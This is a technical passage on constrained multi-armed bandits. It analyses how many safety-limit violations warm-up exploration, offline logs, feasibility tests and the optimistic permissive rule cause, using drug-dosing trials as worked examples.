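The simulation treats these rates as the true ones, but the trial enrolled only 237 patients, fewer than 50 per dose. With so few patients, the standard error of the rate at 25 mg is about 0.06, which is more than the 0.049 by which that rate exceeds the limit of 0.21. The trial data are therefore not enough to tell whether the 25 mg dose meets the limit. The rate at 25 mg is also higher than at 75 mg or 150 mg, which may be pure chance.

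To rule out the 25 mg dose, the learner needs enough data to lift its lower confidence bound above the limit. *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (2025) uses the same criterion to declare an action infeasible. With K doses and two bounds on each, a union bound gives each bound a failure probability of δ/(2K), so the half-width after n tries is

w = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) ).

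The observed rate may itself be too low by as much as w, and the lower bound lies another w below it. The lower bound is therefore sure to reach the limit only when 2w is no larger than the excess Γ. Solving for n gives

n ≥ 2 ln(2K/δ) / Γ².

For K = 5, δ = 0.05 and Γ = 0.049, that is 2 × 5.30/0.0024, or about 4,400 tries per dose. A uniform warm-up tries all five doses equally often, so it takes about 22,000 patients, more than 90 times as many as the real trial had. About 8,800 of them receive an infeasible dose. The summed excess is 4,400 × (0.049 + 0.083), or roughly 580 infections more than the limit allows.

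Part of this is due to Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the most variable costs possible. A normal approximation with the same error probabilities needs about 2,000 tries per dose, which still causes 4,000 violations. The uniform schedule also contributes. By the same formula, about 1,540 tries are enough to rule out the 300 mg dose, so the remaining 2,900 patients on it are exposed unnecessarily. A learner that checks its confidence bounds as it goes can stop trying that dose much earlier.

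The number of tries depends mainly on the excess. With five actions and δ = 0.05:

| Excess Γ | Tries to rule out one action | Summed excess from those tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 265 | 53 |
| 0.10 | 1,060 | 106 |
| 0.05 | 4,240 | 212 |
| 0.01 | 106,000 | 1,060 |

Halving the excess quadruples the number of violations and doubles the total harm, even though each violation is milder. Trying to detect every infeasible action therefore causes many violations and a lot of harm. It makes more sense to decide first how large an excess is worth detecting, and to accept that the warm-up will leave smaller ones undecided.

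A small change in the limit can matter as much as the doses themselves. At a limit of 0.20, the 150 mg dose becomes infeasible because it exceeds the limit by 0.009, and ruling it out takes about 131,000 tries. Chen and colleagues chose 0.21 partly because the excesses are then large enough to have a visible effect in runs of about 50,000 rounds. They also use the example to argue against judging a method only by its number of violations, because excesses too small to detect in practice can make that number very large.

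### Why no learner can test an unknown action safely

Could a better design find the infeasible doses without giving them to anyone? Pacchiano and colleagues argue that this is impossible if the actions have nothing in common. The argument has four premises:

1. The limit applies to the mean cost of every action the learner takes, from the first round on, and the learner must meet it throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the true costs are.
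2. The learner observes the cost only of the action it takes.
3. It starts with no information about the cost of some action u.
4. Results for the other actions carry no information about u.

The exact argument compares two hypothetical worlds. In world A, u is feasible and has the highest reward. World B is identical except that u is infeasible. Until the learner first tries u, its results follow the same distribution in both worlds, so the probability that it ever tries u is also the same. In world B, trying u even once breaks the limit, so the guarantee requires this probability to be at most δ. The probability is therefore at most δ in world A too, even though trying u there would not break the limit.

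The learner therefore almost never identifies u as the best action. If u earns 0.3 more per round than the next-best feasible action, the expected regret over 1,000 rounds at δ = 0.05 is at least 0.95 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 285, and it grows in proportion to the length of the run. A warm-up that always tries u avoids this loss, but in world B it always breaks the limit. No choice of order, timing or statistical method changes this, because the two worlds produce the same data until the harm occurs.

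A learner can escape only if one of the premises is false. Premise 4 fails when the actions share structure, for example when cost is linear in dose. The learner then also needs a safe action to start from. Suppose it can mix the safe action with a new one, and knows only that mean costs are at most 1. A mixture with a fraction γ of the new action has a cost of at most (1 − γ)c₀ + γ, which meets the limit as long as

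γ ≤ (τ − c₀) / (1 − c₀).

At a limit of 0.35, a learner that starts from a placebo with no toxic effects can begin with 35% of a full dose. If it starts from a treatment that harms a quarter of patients, the first step can be only 13%. Each result also provides information about the full dose, because the costs of both lie on the same straight line. Pacchiano and colleagues require the action set to contain every point on the line between the safe action and each other action. Doses and budgets fit this requirement naturally, but a choice between surgery and a pill does not, because no treatment lies halfway between them. The method also assumes that cost changes linearly between the two actions, so a drug that is harmless up to some threshold and toxic beyond it would mislead the learner.

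Dragazis and Pacchiano also treat the first round separately, because the learner has no observations yet. Their limit applies to realized cost, so the first dose must also leave room for noise. With the tolerance of 0.05 and noise bound of 0.2 used earlier, a patient whose mean cost at full strength could be as high as 1 can start at a strength of about 0.23.

A warm-up can avoid violations by using only the safe action. Pacchiano and colleagues suggest this when the learner knows that an action is safe but not how far its cost lies below the limit. The learner repeats the action until it has a good estimate of this slack, which takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/(τ − c₀)². These rounds sacrifice reward but cause no violations. They show the learner how much it can safely explore, but not the rewards or costs of the other actions.

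Premise 3 fails if the learner has prior data on u, such as records from an earlier policy. Premise 1 fails if the limit applies to a randomized policy on average, or if enforcement is soft. Neither failure makes the first try of u safe for the person who receives it.

### What forced exploration buys when costs change

Whether a warm-up's violations are worth accepting depends on what the learner gains from it. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, describe both the violations and the gain. They study a bandit with K actions and no contexts, where the rewards and costs may change from round to round. They measure the changes in cost with a number C, which is the total amount by which the mean costs differ from fixed values over the whole run. If one action's mean cost differs from its fixed value by 0.1 for ten rounds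 and nothing else changes, C is 1.

Their algorithm first tries every action ⌈T^β⌉ times, where the user chooses β between 0 and 1. After that, it selects among the randomized policies that the cost data have not ruled out. The violation in their bounds is the summed excess of the policy, not a count of rounds. The forced exploration adds a term

K(T^β + 1)

to the bound on this violation, and the authors note that the violation gets no benefit from it in return. The learner would keep the violation under control just as well by starting directly with the second phase.

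The benefit is in the regret. Changing costs distort the estimate for an action by an amount of order C/n after n tries. If n is small, the distortion may be enough to exclude the best policy, and the learner may then never collect the data that would correct the mistake. Trying every action T^β times at the start limits the distortion to about C/T^β. The resulting term in the regret bound is

(2C/ρ) T^(1−β),

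where ρ is the margin by which some action stays within every limit in every round. If the learner could see the costs of all actions in each round, its estimates would improve without forced tries. For that case, Stradi and colleagues have an algorithm with no exploration phase, whose regret and violation are both of order √T + C, apart from logarithmic factors.

Here are the two terms for five actions, a million rounds, C = 1 and ρ = 0.2:

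| β | Forced tries per action | Term added to the violation bound | Regret term due to changing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32 | 163 | 316,000 |
| 0.50 | 1,000 | 5,005 | 10,000 |
| 0.75 | 31,623 | 158,000 | 316 |

The forced rounds add the same K(T^β + 1) to the regret bound, so that bound is also poor at β = 0.75. At β = 0.50, the exploration seems acceptable for an application that can tolerate some violations. The violation bound has another term of order √T, which is about 288,000 in this example with a single limit and δ = 0.05, so the 5,005 from the forced rounds barely changes the guarantee.

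These are worst-case bounds, and the term for forced exploration is very pessimistic because it counts every forced round as exceeding the limit by the maximum of 1. With the arthritis doses, trying each one 1,000 times would produce a total excess of 132 rather than 5,005, though 2,000 patients would still receive an infeasible dose.

Stradi and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that any algorithm for this problem that keeps the violation to order √T must sometimes have regret that grows faster than √T. If the mean costs never change, C is zero, and so is the regret term that forced exploration reduces. The exploration phase then only increases the bounds on regret and violation.

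## Getting starting data without risky trials

A hospital that has prescribed a drug for years already has data that a warm-up would otherwise collect from new patients. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of such a hospital, which cannot run new experiments on past patients but can learn from their records. With these records, the impossibility argument no longer applies, because it assumes the learner knows nothing about an action's cost. Tests outside the live run and predictions from a model can serve the same purpose.

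### How old records enter the bounds

A useful record contains a context, the action someone took and the cost that followed. If the learner treats each action separately, a record counts as one more try of that action. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes this direct method for rewards. The method averages logged and live results together and uses their total number as n in Hoeffding's bound.

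In the linear model, each logged record updates the matrix V and the ridge estimate before the run starts, and each live round then updates them in the same way.

*Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Kitamura and Tan, 2026) pools logged and live rewards in the same way, so the learner starts as if it had carried out the logged trials itself.

How many records does it take to clear an action? Suppose the action's mean cost is 0.12 and the limit is 0.20. As in the calculation for ruling an action out, the half-width w may be at most half the distance to the limit, here 0.04. At δ = 0.01, Hoeffding's bound gives

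n = ln(1/δ) / (2w²) = 4.605 / 0.0032 ≈ 1,440 records.

With 360 records, w is 0.08, and the log is enough to show that the action is within the limit only if the observed average is 0.12 or lower, which has about an even chance of happening. Checking 18 combinations of subgroup and dose raises the requirement from 1,440 to about 2,340 records for each combination. A larger log, with about 5,760 records of the same action, would also be enough to measure the slack, showing that the action's cost is at least 0.04 below the limit.

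These figures assume that the old policy did not react to earlier results. If doctors stopped using a drug after a few bad outcomes, the records are not independent samples. The self-normalized interval from the linear model allows for such choices but is wider. In the earlier two-drug example, narrowing that interval to a half-width of 0.04 for drug A takes about 8,100 full doses of A.

Suppose the log contains 10,000 full doses of A, with an average cost of 0.12, and no doses of B. The half-width is 0.036 for a full dose of A and 3.6 for a full dose of B. At a limit of 0.20, the log is enough to show that a full dose of A is safe when combined with at most 2% of a full dose of B. With a million records of A, the maximum for B would still be 2%, because those records contain no information about B.

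### What a cautious policy leaves out

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* calls this problem coverage and treats it as the central challenge of learning from fixed data. Even a very long log contains no records of an action the old policy never chose. If the policy chose an action in 2% of cases, the log needs 72,000 records to include 1,440 of that action.

A cautious policy avoids actions that seem dangerous, so its records tend to lack data on the actions that are riskiest to test. In the invented warm-up with five actions and 190 expected violations, suppose the old policy used only actions 1, 2 and 5. Its records could replace 600 of the 1,000 tries, but those tries account for only 30 of the expected violations. The other 160 come from actions 3 and 4, which the learner would still have to test.

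Chandak, Tkachuk and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian-Width Bounds for Offline-to-Online Linear Bandits*, measure how much exploration remains when a log covers all but k of d feature directions well. Their algorithm has regret of order k√T, apart from logarithmic factors, compared with d√T for a learner without a log. With 20 feature directions, two of them poorly covered, and 10,000 rounds, these expressions equal 200 and 2,000. To get this reduction, the log needs the equivalent of 90,000 full-length records in each well-covered direction. The algorithm doesn't account for the safety limit, so it concentrates its remaining exploration in the directions the old policy avoided.

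Showing that an action is safe takes much less data coverage than proving it is the best, which also requires data on its serious alternatives. For safety, the learner needs only records of that action or of actions with similar features. *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes a similar distinction: a learner may find a near-optimal policy from a log that is too narrow to verify that the policy is near-optimal. A log from a cautious policy is therefore often enough to identify a safe action, usually the one that policy chose most, and the learner can explore outward from there. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (2024) uses data from a related task to find safe regions that are cut off from the starting one, which outward exploration alone would miss.

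A company that still runs its old policy can also improve the log before the new learner takes over, commonly by mixing some random choices into that policy. Zhu and Kveton (2021), in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, show that this mixture meets their safety requirement but collects less information than a better-designed policy could. If the safety limit applies to each action, even a small share of random choices can violate it.

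### When the old policy knew more than the log

If a log omits the reason an action was chosen, adding more records cannot correct it. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) defines an unmeasured confounder as a variable that affects both the action and the outcome but is missing from the data. According to *Deconfounded Warm-Start Thompson Sampling with Applications to Precision Medicine* (2025), unmeasured confounders in health records could include a patient's income, genetic risk or earlier illnesses.

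Suppose half the patients in a subgroup are frail, but the log does not record frailty. A strong dose harms 12% of robust patients and 50% of frail ones. Doctors could see who was frail and gave the dose only to robust patients, so the harm rate in the log is 12%. With 1,440 records, the learner judges the dose safe under a 20% limit and starts giving it to everyone in the subgroup, where the true harm rate is 31%. If doctors had instead kept the dose for the sickest patients, the bias would go the other way, and the learner might rule out a dose that meets the limit.

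Pooling makes this mistake slow to correct. On average, the pooled upper bound rises above 0.20 only after about 450 new patients have received the dose, and the pooled lower bound only after about 1,840. The new results alone would rule out the dose after about 190 patients. Bareinboim and colleagues found the same effect for rewards in a simulation with two actions. A learner that started from 5,000 confounded records did not fully correct its estimates until the end of a 10,000-round run, while a learner without those records found the better action after a few rounds.

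A confounded log still puts some limits on the true cost. If the old policy chose the action in a share p of cases, with an average cost of ĉ, the log says nothing about what the action would have cost in the remaining cases. Those costs could all have been 0 or all 1, so the true mean c satisfies

pĉ ≤ c ≤ pĉ + (1 − p).

Bareinboim and colleagues call these the natural bounds and use them to clip a learner's confidence bounds on reward. For the strong dose, with p = 0.5, the bounds run from 0.06 to 0.56. This range includes the true cost of 0.31 but is too wide to show whether the dose is within the safety limit. Even without sampling error, the bounds can show that an action with an observed cost of 0.12 is safe only if p is at least 0.80/0.88, or 91%. They can therefore confirm that a policy's routine choice is safe, but can almost never do so for an action it used selectively. *Robustly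 Improving Bandit Algorithms with Confounded and Selection Biased Offline Data* (2023) derives bounds of this kind for individual user profiles, including when some records are selectively missing from the logs.

If the old policy chose its actions at random, with probabilities that depended only on recorded information, no unrecorded factor can have influenced the choice. Lin, Yang and Mo (2026), in *Action-Centered Causal Bandits for Budget-Constrained Promotion Targeting*, have to assume this for their log, along with a minimum probability for every action. In the live run, this holds by design because their algorithm makes the random draws itself.

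### When costs have changed

Even a perfect log only records costs as they were when it was collected. If costs have risen since then, the learner's upper bounds on cost are too low, and it may approve actions that exceed the safety limit. If costs have fallen, the learner is just more cautious than it needs to be.

Han, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits*, allow for change by adding a second term to the width. Before the run starts, the half-width for an action with features x is

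β‖x‖ + ρ√(xᵀM⁻¹x).

The first term is the usual one and shrinks as the log grows. The second does not depend on the number of records. The matrix M describes which directions are likely to have stayed stable, and ρ sets the overall amount of change allowed. For a single action, this amounts to adding the largest plausible rise in its mean cost to the upper bound. For the action with a cost of 0.12 and a limit of 0.20:

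| Largest plausible rise since the log | Half-width needed | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 1,440 |
| 0.03 | 0.025 | 3,680 |
| 0.06 | 0.01 | 23,000 |
| 0.08 | 0 | no number is enough |

The user has to supply the allowance, ρ, for how much the past may differ from the present. *Contextual Online Pricing with (Biased) Offline Data* (2025) likewise assumes a known bound on this difference. Han and colleagues also estimate the allowance from live results, but there are none in the first round. They acknowledge that if ρ is too small, their theorem doesn't apply and the log gives only a heuristic warm start.

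The algorithm's safeguard for rewards does not carry over to a cost limit. It computes one interval from live data and another from the pooled data, then uses the tighter bound. With costs, this rule would permit an action as soon as either upper bound fell within the limit, so an allowance that is too small could cause violations from the first round.

If a log omits no confounder and the allowance for change is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every action cleared using the log is feasible. Neither condition can be confirmed from the log alone.

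### Testing feasibility separately from performance

Sometimes a team can test an action's safety without using the action on anyone. Drug developers measure solubility in a laboratory, and engineers can test a database setting for failures before they deploy it. *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* studies how to divide effort between such tests and tests of performance. The setting has no contexts and K actions, each with one performance measure and N safety measures. In each round, the learner chooses an action and tests one of its measures. The learner aims to find the best feasible action with probability at least 1 − δ, using as few tests as possible.

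The algorithm rules out an action as soon as the action fails one safety measure, but declares it feasible only when it passes all N, using the same confidence bounds as before. It also drops any action whose upper bound on performance is below the lower bound of an action already shown to be feasible, without having to determine whether the dropped action is safe.

Ruling out an infeasible action takes a number of tests proportional to 1/Γ², where Γ is the largest amount by which it exceeds a safety limit. Showing that it performs worse than the best feasible action takes a number proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the difference in performance. For one simulated action with Γ = 0.15 and Δ = 0.4, these values are about 44 and 6, so it is much quicker to reject the action for poor performance. The paper proves that every algorithm needs at least the smaller of the two numbers of tests for each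 action it rejects, and that its own algorithm comes within logarithmic factors of this minimum as δ approaches zero. In a simulation with several kinds of bad action, testing all safety measures first took 4.0 times as many tests as the paper's algorithm, and testing performance first took 3.5 times as many.

The paper also simulates the arthritis trial, now with limits of 0.25 on infections and 0.50 on adverse events of any kind. Only the 150 mg dose is feasible. Even the placebo exceeds the second limit, because 58% of the patients who took it reported an adverse event. A placebo is thus a safe action only for harms that the treatment itself causes.

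The guarantee covers the final choice, and the algorithm counts tests without accounting for whether they harm anyone. Separate testing prevents violations only if the tests are harmless and measure the same quantity that the safety limit restricts in live use. Measuring infections in patients doesn't meet the first condition, because someone has to take the dose. A toxicity test on cells is harmless but may not measure the same quantity.

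### Systems that start from tests or predictions

*OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends each user request to one of ten language models. Before deployment, every model answers every prompt in a training set, and a separate ridge regression learns to predict each model's reward. All ten regressions therefore cover the same prompts, and no hidden preference for certain models can bias them. The version submitted to a public benchmark then trained as a bandit on stored results, so its early exploration affected no users. It scored 72.1, compared with 69.8 to 70.7 for bandits that started without such training and 70.3 for always using the best single model.

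OrcaRouter sets no limit on price, delay or failures. Its reward is the quality of the answer minus a penalty for each, so a large enough gain in quality can outweigh any of them. After deployment, the router can either keep learning or run frozen, without exploration. The frozen mode avoids risky trials but leaves any mistake in the initial estimates uncorrected.

Shteingart, Sapio and colleagues (2026), in *NCCL-BOT*, start from predictions instead of records. NVIDIA's NCCL library can move data between graphics processors in several ways, and a built-in model predicts how long each will take. NCCL-BOT first removes every option whose predicted time is more than twice the shortest. It then treats each remaining prediction as about three past measurements (a *pseudo-count* of 2.89), and a bandit learns from the actual times.

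In replayed measurements from one system, the bandit was on average 1.6% slower than the best option. A bandit without the predictions was 4.8% slower, even after separate tuning. The filter nearly halved exploration and never removed the fastest option. The model's own choice was more than 10% slower than the best option in 19 of 154 situations, compared with only one for the bandit's choice. On two newer systems, the bandit reduced the number of these large slowdowns from 16 to 8 on one but increased it from 10 to 13 on the other.

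Shteingart and colleagues state that their filter and warm start don't guarantee a limit on losses relative to a baseline policy, as a conservative bandit does. Pseudo-counts narrow an interval as real data would, even though they aren't observations. So if the prediction for a harmful action is too favorable, the learner becomes confident in it without evidence.

Lin and colleagues at LinkedIn use a log more carefully in their promotion system. The log sets the starting estimates, but the matrix V starts without any logged data, so the records do not count as live trials. The system never exceeds its budget, however poor the log is, because each promotion's price is known in advance and the system excludes any promotion that the remaining budget cannot cover. The same check would not work for toxicity, which the learner observes only after the patient has taken the dose.

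## Trying actions until the data rule them out

Most live runs start with some actions that records, tests and predictions haven't shown to be either within the limit or over it. The permissive rule lets the learner use these actions until the data show that they exceed the limit. This causes violations, but the learner can drop an infeasible action as soon as the evidence is strong enough, whereas a warm-up continues to its scheduled end.

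### How the rule works

Chen and colleagues call the rule doubly optimistic because it gives each action the benefit of the doubt on both cost and reward. In each round, the learner

1. computes a lower confidence bound on the mean cost of each action;
2. keeps every action whose lower bound is at most τ;
3. computes an upper confidence bound on the mean reward of each action it has kept;
4. chooses the action with the highest upper bound and adds the result to its data.

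With the invented results for subgroup 2 from earlier, a limit of 0.35 and only doses 1, 3, 5 and 6 available, the data rule out dose 6, so the learner keeps the other three. If their observed efficacy matches the true values, the upper bounds on reward are 0.58 for dose 1 (ten patients), 0.45 for dose 3 and 0.75 for dose 5 (100 patients each). The learner therefore gives the next patient dose 5, which is infeasible. If 45% of patients on dose 5 continue to have toxic reactions, the lower bound on its toxicity rate passes 0.35 after 231 patients, and the learner switches to dose 1.

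The basic version still includes some forced exploration, because the learner tries each of the K actions once before applying the rule. Every infeasible action therefore causes at least one violation.

The data never rule out an action permanently. The bounds widen slowly as the rounds pass so that they stay reliable over a run of any length, and only new tries of an action narrow them again. The lower bound of an abandoned action therefore falls until it reaches the limit. The learner may then try the action again, which happens less and less often but never stops.

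### Why violations grow only with the logarithm of T

Suppose an action's mean cost is τ + Γ and the learner has tried it n times, with an average cost of ĉ. With Hoeffding's bound, the half-width is at most

w = √(γ / (2n)), where γ = ln T + 3 ln ln T.

The learner keeps the action only while ĉ − w ≤ τ. During the first 2γ/Γ² tries, w is larger than Γ/2, so the data may not rule out the action. The derivation assumes the worst case, in which the learner makes all of these tries.

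After that, w is at most Γ/2, so the action can survive only if its observed average is at least Γ/2 below its true mean. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this after n tries is at most exp(−nΓ²/2). However many rounds pass, the learner can make its next try after exactly n tries only once. The expected number of further tries is therefore at most the sum of these probabilities over n, a geometric series that adds up to no more than 4/Γ². Altogether,

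E[number of tries] ≤ (2 ln T + 6 ln ln T + 4) / Γ².

For long runs, the first term dominates. Doubling a run's length adds only about 1.4/Γ² tries to it, or about 140 when the excess Γ is 0.10.

The rule must also avoid excluding the best feasible action by mistake. Chen and colleagues prove that this happens in at most e ln ln T + 4e rounds in expectation, or about 17 in a run of 50,000. In all other rounds, the rule can compare the best action with the others, so the usual argument for UCB applies. After about 2 ln T/Δ² tries of a feasible action that earns Δ less than the best one, the rule stops choosing it over the best one.

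Some actions are both infeasible and less rewarding than the best feasible action. The learner stops choosing such an action once either problem becomes clear, so the larger of Γ and Δ determines how many times the learner tries it. In simulations of 20,000 rounds, dividing the smaller of the two by ten barely changed the regret.

### The arthritis doses again

Chen and colleagues' bound for yes-or-no outcomes replaces 2Γ² with the relative entropy

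d(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)),

which measures how easily data can distinguish a true rate a from a rate b. The main term of their theorem says that the learner chooses an infeasible action about ln T/D times. Here D is the larger of two entropies, one comparing the action's cost with the limit and the other comparing its reward with that of the best feasible action. The second counts only if the action's reward is lower.

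At a limit of 0.21, the best feasible dose is 75 mg, with an efficacy of 0.469. The two infeasible doses are 25 mg, with an efficacy of 0.340, and 300 mg, with an efficacy of 0.537:

| Dose | Tries needed, judged by infections | Tries needed, judged by efficacy | Tries in 50,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mg | 146 ln T | 29 ln T | 315 |
| 300 mg | 52 ln T | no limit | 565 |

The total is about 81 ln T, or 880 infeasible choices in 50,000 rounds. The uniform warm-up calculated earlier gave an infeasible dose to 8,800 patients, ten times as many. The expected summed excess falls from about 580 infections to 62. Much of the reduction comes from the 25 mg dose. Its infection rate is so close to the limit that ruling it out on infections alone would take almost 1,600 patients, but its poor efficacy becomes clear much sooner.

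The figure of 880 leaves out terms that grow more slowly than ln T but are still large at 50,000 rounds, so it is not a guarantee. With those terms included, the proof gives a bound of about 4,800. In practice the permissive rule seems to do much better than this full bound. Over 500 simulated runs with these doses, the average number of infeasible choices stayed well below 81 ln T. However, the warm-up determines whether each dose is feasible at a stated confidence, which the permissive rule does not.

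Lowering the limit to 0.19 makes the 150 mg dose infeasible, since it exceeds that limit by 0.019. By the theorem's formula, the total number of infeasible choices then rises to about 940 ln T, or 10,000 in 50,000 rounds. Chen and colleagues give a rough figure of 1,500 ln T. At a limit of 0.20, which the dose exceeds by only 0.009, they expect the learner to need about 100,000 rounds just to reduce its use of this dose to a third of patients.

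### No learner can do much better

Could a cleverer rule avoid these violations? Chen and colleagues answer by comparing two possible worlds, as in the argument about untested actions. In the first, action k is infeasible. In the second, its mean cost is no higher than the limit and its reward is slightly above that of every other feasible action, so the learner ought to choose it nearly always. A learner that performs well in both worlds must try k often enough to tell them apart. If rewards and costs are independent and either 1 or 0, then for long runs the expected number of tries is at least

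ln T / (reward entropy + cost entropy).

The lower bound contains the sum of the two entropies and the permissive rule's upper bound contains the larger of them, so the two bounds differ by at most a factor of two. For the arthritis doses, the lower bound totals about 77 ln T, compared with 81 ln T for the rule. The small difference comes from the 25 mg dose, where a method that combined the evidence from infections and efficacy might save a few tries.

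This result applies only to learners that do well on every problem of this type, so it does not cover one that never tries an unfamiliar action.

### Comparison with methods for average limits

Chen and colleagues also compared the rule with two methods that choose a randomized policy in each round. One is designed for a limit on total cost over the run, and the other, by Pacchiano and colleagues, is designed for a limit on the policy's average cost. The test had four actions, with mean costs of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and a limit of 0.5. The third and fourth actions both had a mean reward of 0.6, so choosing the fourth, which exceeded the limit, gained nothing over the third.

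In 50,000 rounds, the permissive rule chose the infeasible action about 550 times. The other two methods each chose it at least 8,000 times, even though always taking the third action was also the best policy under an average limit. A method that can mix actions has many more policies to compare, including some mixtures that contain the infeasible action.

When the third action's reward was 0.5 instead, a half-and-half mixture of the second and fourth actions was exactly as good as the third action under an average limit. The two policy methods then settled on one or the other essentially at random, and their violations grew in proportion to the length of the run. The mixture is a correct solution under the average limit these methods were built for, so the experiment shows the danger of using them when the limit applies to each action.

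### Random draws in place of bounds

Thompson sampling is a common alternative to UCB. For each action, the learner keeps a probability distribution over the mean reward. It draws one value from each distribution and chooses the action with the highest draw. Chen and colleagues got better results on the arthritis doses when they replaced the upper bounds on reward with these draws. It seems natural to treat cost the same way, drawing one value for each action and keeping the actions whose draw is at most τ.

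This fails if the best action's mean cost is exactly τ. As data accumulate, the learner's distribution for that cost narrows around τ, but about half of it remains above the limit. The best action therefore keeps failing the check in about half of all rounds, and the learner must then choose something worse. Reward draws don't have this problem because the learner compares them with one another, and as their distributions narrow, the best action has the highest draw more and more often.

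In a simulation of 10,000 rounds with three actions, regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds when the best action was exactly at the safety limit, and more slowly when that action was below the limit. If the action is below the limit by s, the learner wrongly excludes it in roughly (ln T)/s² of T rounds, so the method still performs poorly when s is small.

The remedy is to replace the random draw with a low quantile of the cost distribution. With the quantile set at 1/(t + 1), the learner in round 10,000 excludes an action only if the probability that its cost is within the limit is below about 1 in 10,000. Combined with reward draws, this version gave the best average results on the arthritis doses, though it may have helped that the simulated outcomes followed exactly the type of distribution the method assumes. This choice of quantile has no proof, and in a separate test it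 produced a few runs with extremely poor results. A more cautious quantile that does have a proof produced no such runs in that test.

### Limits on tail risk, and problems with no feasible action

Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan (2020), in *Constrained regret minimization for multi-criterion multi-armed bandits*, apply the permissive rule to financial losses. Their algorithm, RC-LCB (also known as CON-LCB), looks for the action with the lowest mean loss, subject to a limit on the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. They call an infeasible action a deceiver if its mean loss is no higher than that of the best feasible action, because the learner can rule it out only by its risk. The 300 mg dose is a deceiver in the same sense.

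As before, the bound on how many times the learner chooses a deceiver grows with ln T/Γ², but Γ is now the excess in tail risk. The bound also contains the factor 1/b², where b is the share of cases in the tail, which is 400 for the worst 5% and 10,000 for the worst 1%. A limit on rare disasters is much harder to learn than a limit on the mean because most results give no information about the tail.

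Kagrecha and colleagues also deal with the case in which the data rule out every action. Their algorithm then chooses the action with the smallest lower bound on risk, which amounts to relaxing the limit just enough to permit one action. At the end of the run, it reports whether any action still seems feasible. If a feasible action exists, the probability that the algorithm wrongly reports none is at most 1/T. Chen and colleagues need no such fallback because they assume that a feasible action exists.

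### The count when costs depend on the context

With contexts, an action has no single excess to put into the formula, and the learner may never see the same context twice. The derivation therefore counts rounds by the size of the excess. It uses the linear model from the beginning, where x is the feature vector of a context and action, and ‖x‖ is the norm that measures how little data lies in that direction. The learner keeps an action if

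⟨x, μ̂⟩ − β‖x‖ ≤ τ.

Suppose all the intervals hold, which has probability at least 1 − δ. The true cost of any action is then at most ⟨x, μ̂⟩ + β‖x‖. For an action that the learner has kept, this is at most τ + 2β‖x‖. The learner can therefore choose an action with an excess of ε or more only if the full width of its interval, 2β‖x‖, is at least ε. Squaring this gives

‖x‖² ≥ ε² / (4β²).

Such choices cannot continue for long, because a choice with a wide interval also adds a lot of information. Each round multiplies the determinant of the matrix V, a measure of the total information collected, by 1 + ‖x‖². If λ = 1 and no feature vector is longer than 1, this determinant starts at 1 and is at most (1 + T/d)^d after T rounds. The sum of ln(1 + ‖x‖²) over the run is therefore at most d ln(1 + T/d). Since ‖x‖² is never more than 1, it is at most twice ln(1 + ‖x‖²), and so

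Σ‖x‖² ≤ 2d ln(1 + T/d).

If M rounds each contribute at least ε²/(4β²) to this sum, then

M ≤ 8β² d ln(1 + T/d) / ε².

The argument doesn't depend on the reward, so the same bound would hold if the learner chose at random among the actions it had kept. Optimism about reward affects only the regret. The bound also holds for any sequence of contexts, as Gangrade and Saligrama point out for both the intervals and the sum of squared widths.

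The bound is useful only for large excesses and long runs. With five features, costs between 0 and 1, cost weights of length at most 1 and δ = 0.01, a run of ten million rounds gives:

| Excess of at least | Maximum number of rounds | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 540,000 | 5% |
| 0.10 | 2.2 million | 22% |
| 0.05 | 8.6 million | 86% |
| 0.02 | 54 million | no guarantee |

In a run of 50,000 rounds, the bound for an excess of 0.20 is 268,000, so it guarantees nothing. β² itself grows with d ln T, so doubling the number of features roughly quadruples the bound.

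Nor can the method bound the total number of violations, because the bound on M grows without limit as ε approaches zero. To exclude an action that is 0.001 over the limit, the learner needs an interval narrower than 0.001, and new contexts can always bring an action whose cost is closer to the limit than that. What the argument does limit is the summed excess. Each round adds at most 2β‖x‖, and the widths themselves sum to at most √(2dT ln(1 + T/d)), so

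S ≤ 2β √(2dT ln(1 + T/d)).

For the ten million rounds above, this is about 464,000, or an average excess of less than 0.05 per round. The learner could still be slightly over the limit in most rounds.

Chen (2024), in *Constrained learning in the bandit setting*, extends the permissive rule to generalized linear models, such as the logistic model, and notes that the rule also covers a choice among finitely many actions whose features depend on the context. Chen argues that having finitely many actions guarantees a smallest gap, which would allow a logarithmic bound. This guarantee holds if the contexts also come from a finite list, but not if a feature such as body weight can take any value.

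In the logistic case, the cost interval is wider by a factor of 1 divided by the smallest slope of the curve, so the data take much longer to rule out an action. In the earlier example, this factor was 150. The algorithm also starts with d forced actions, one for each feature direction, regardless of their cost. In a trial of drug combinations, that could mean giving a full dose of each drug on its own.

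### When the learner can choose any dose

If the learner can adjust a dose continuously, the best dose is often exactly at the limit, and the difficulty is finding that limit. In *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022) prove that for every method there are problems on which regret, summed excess or both must grow in proportion to √T. These include problems that would be easy if the learner knew the limits in advance.

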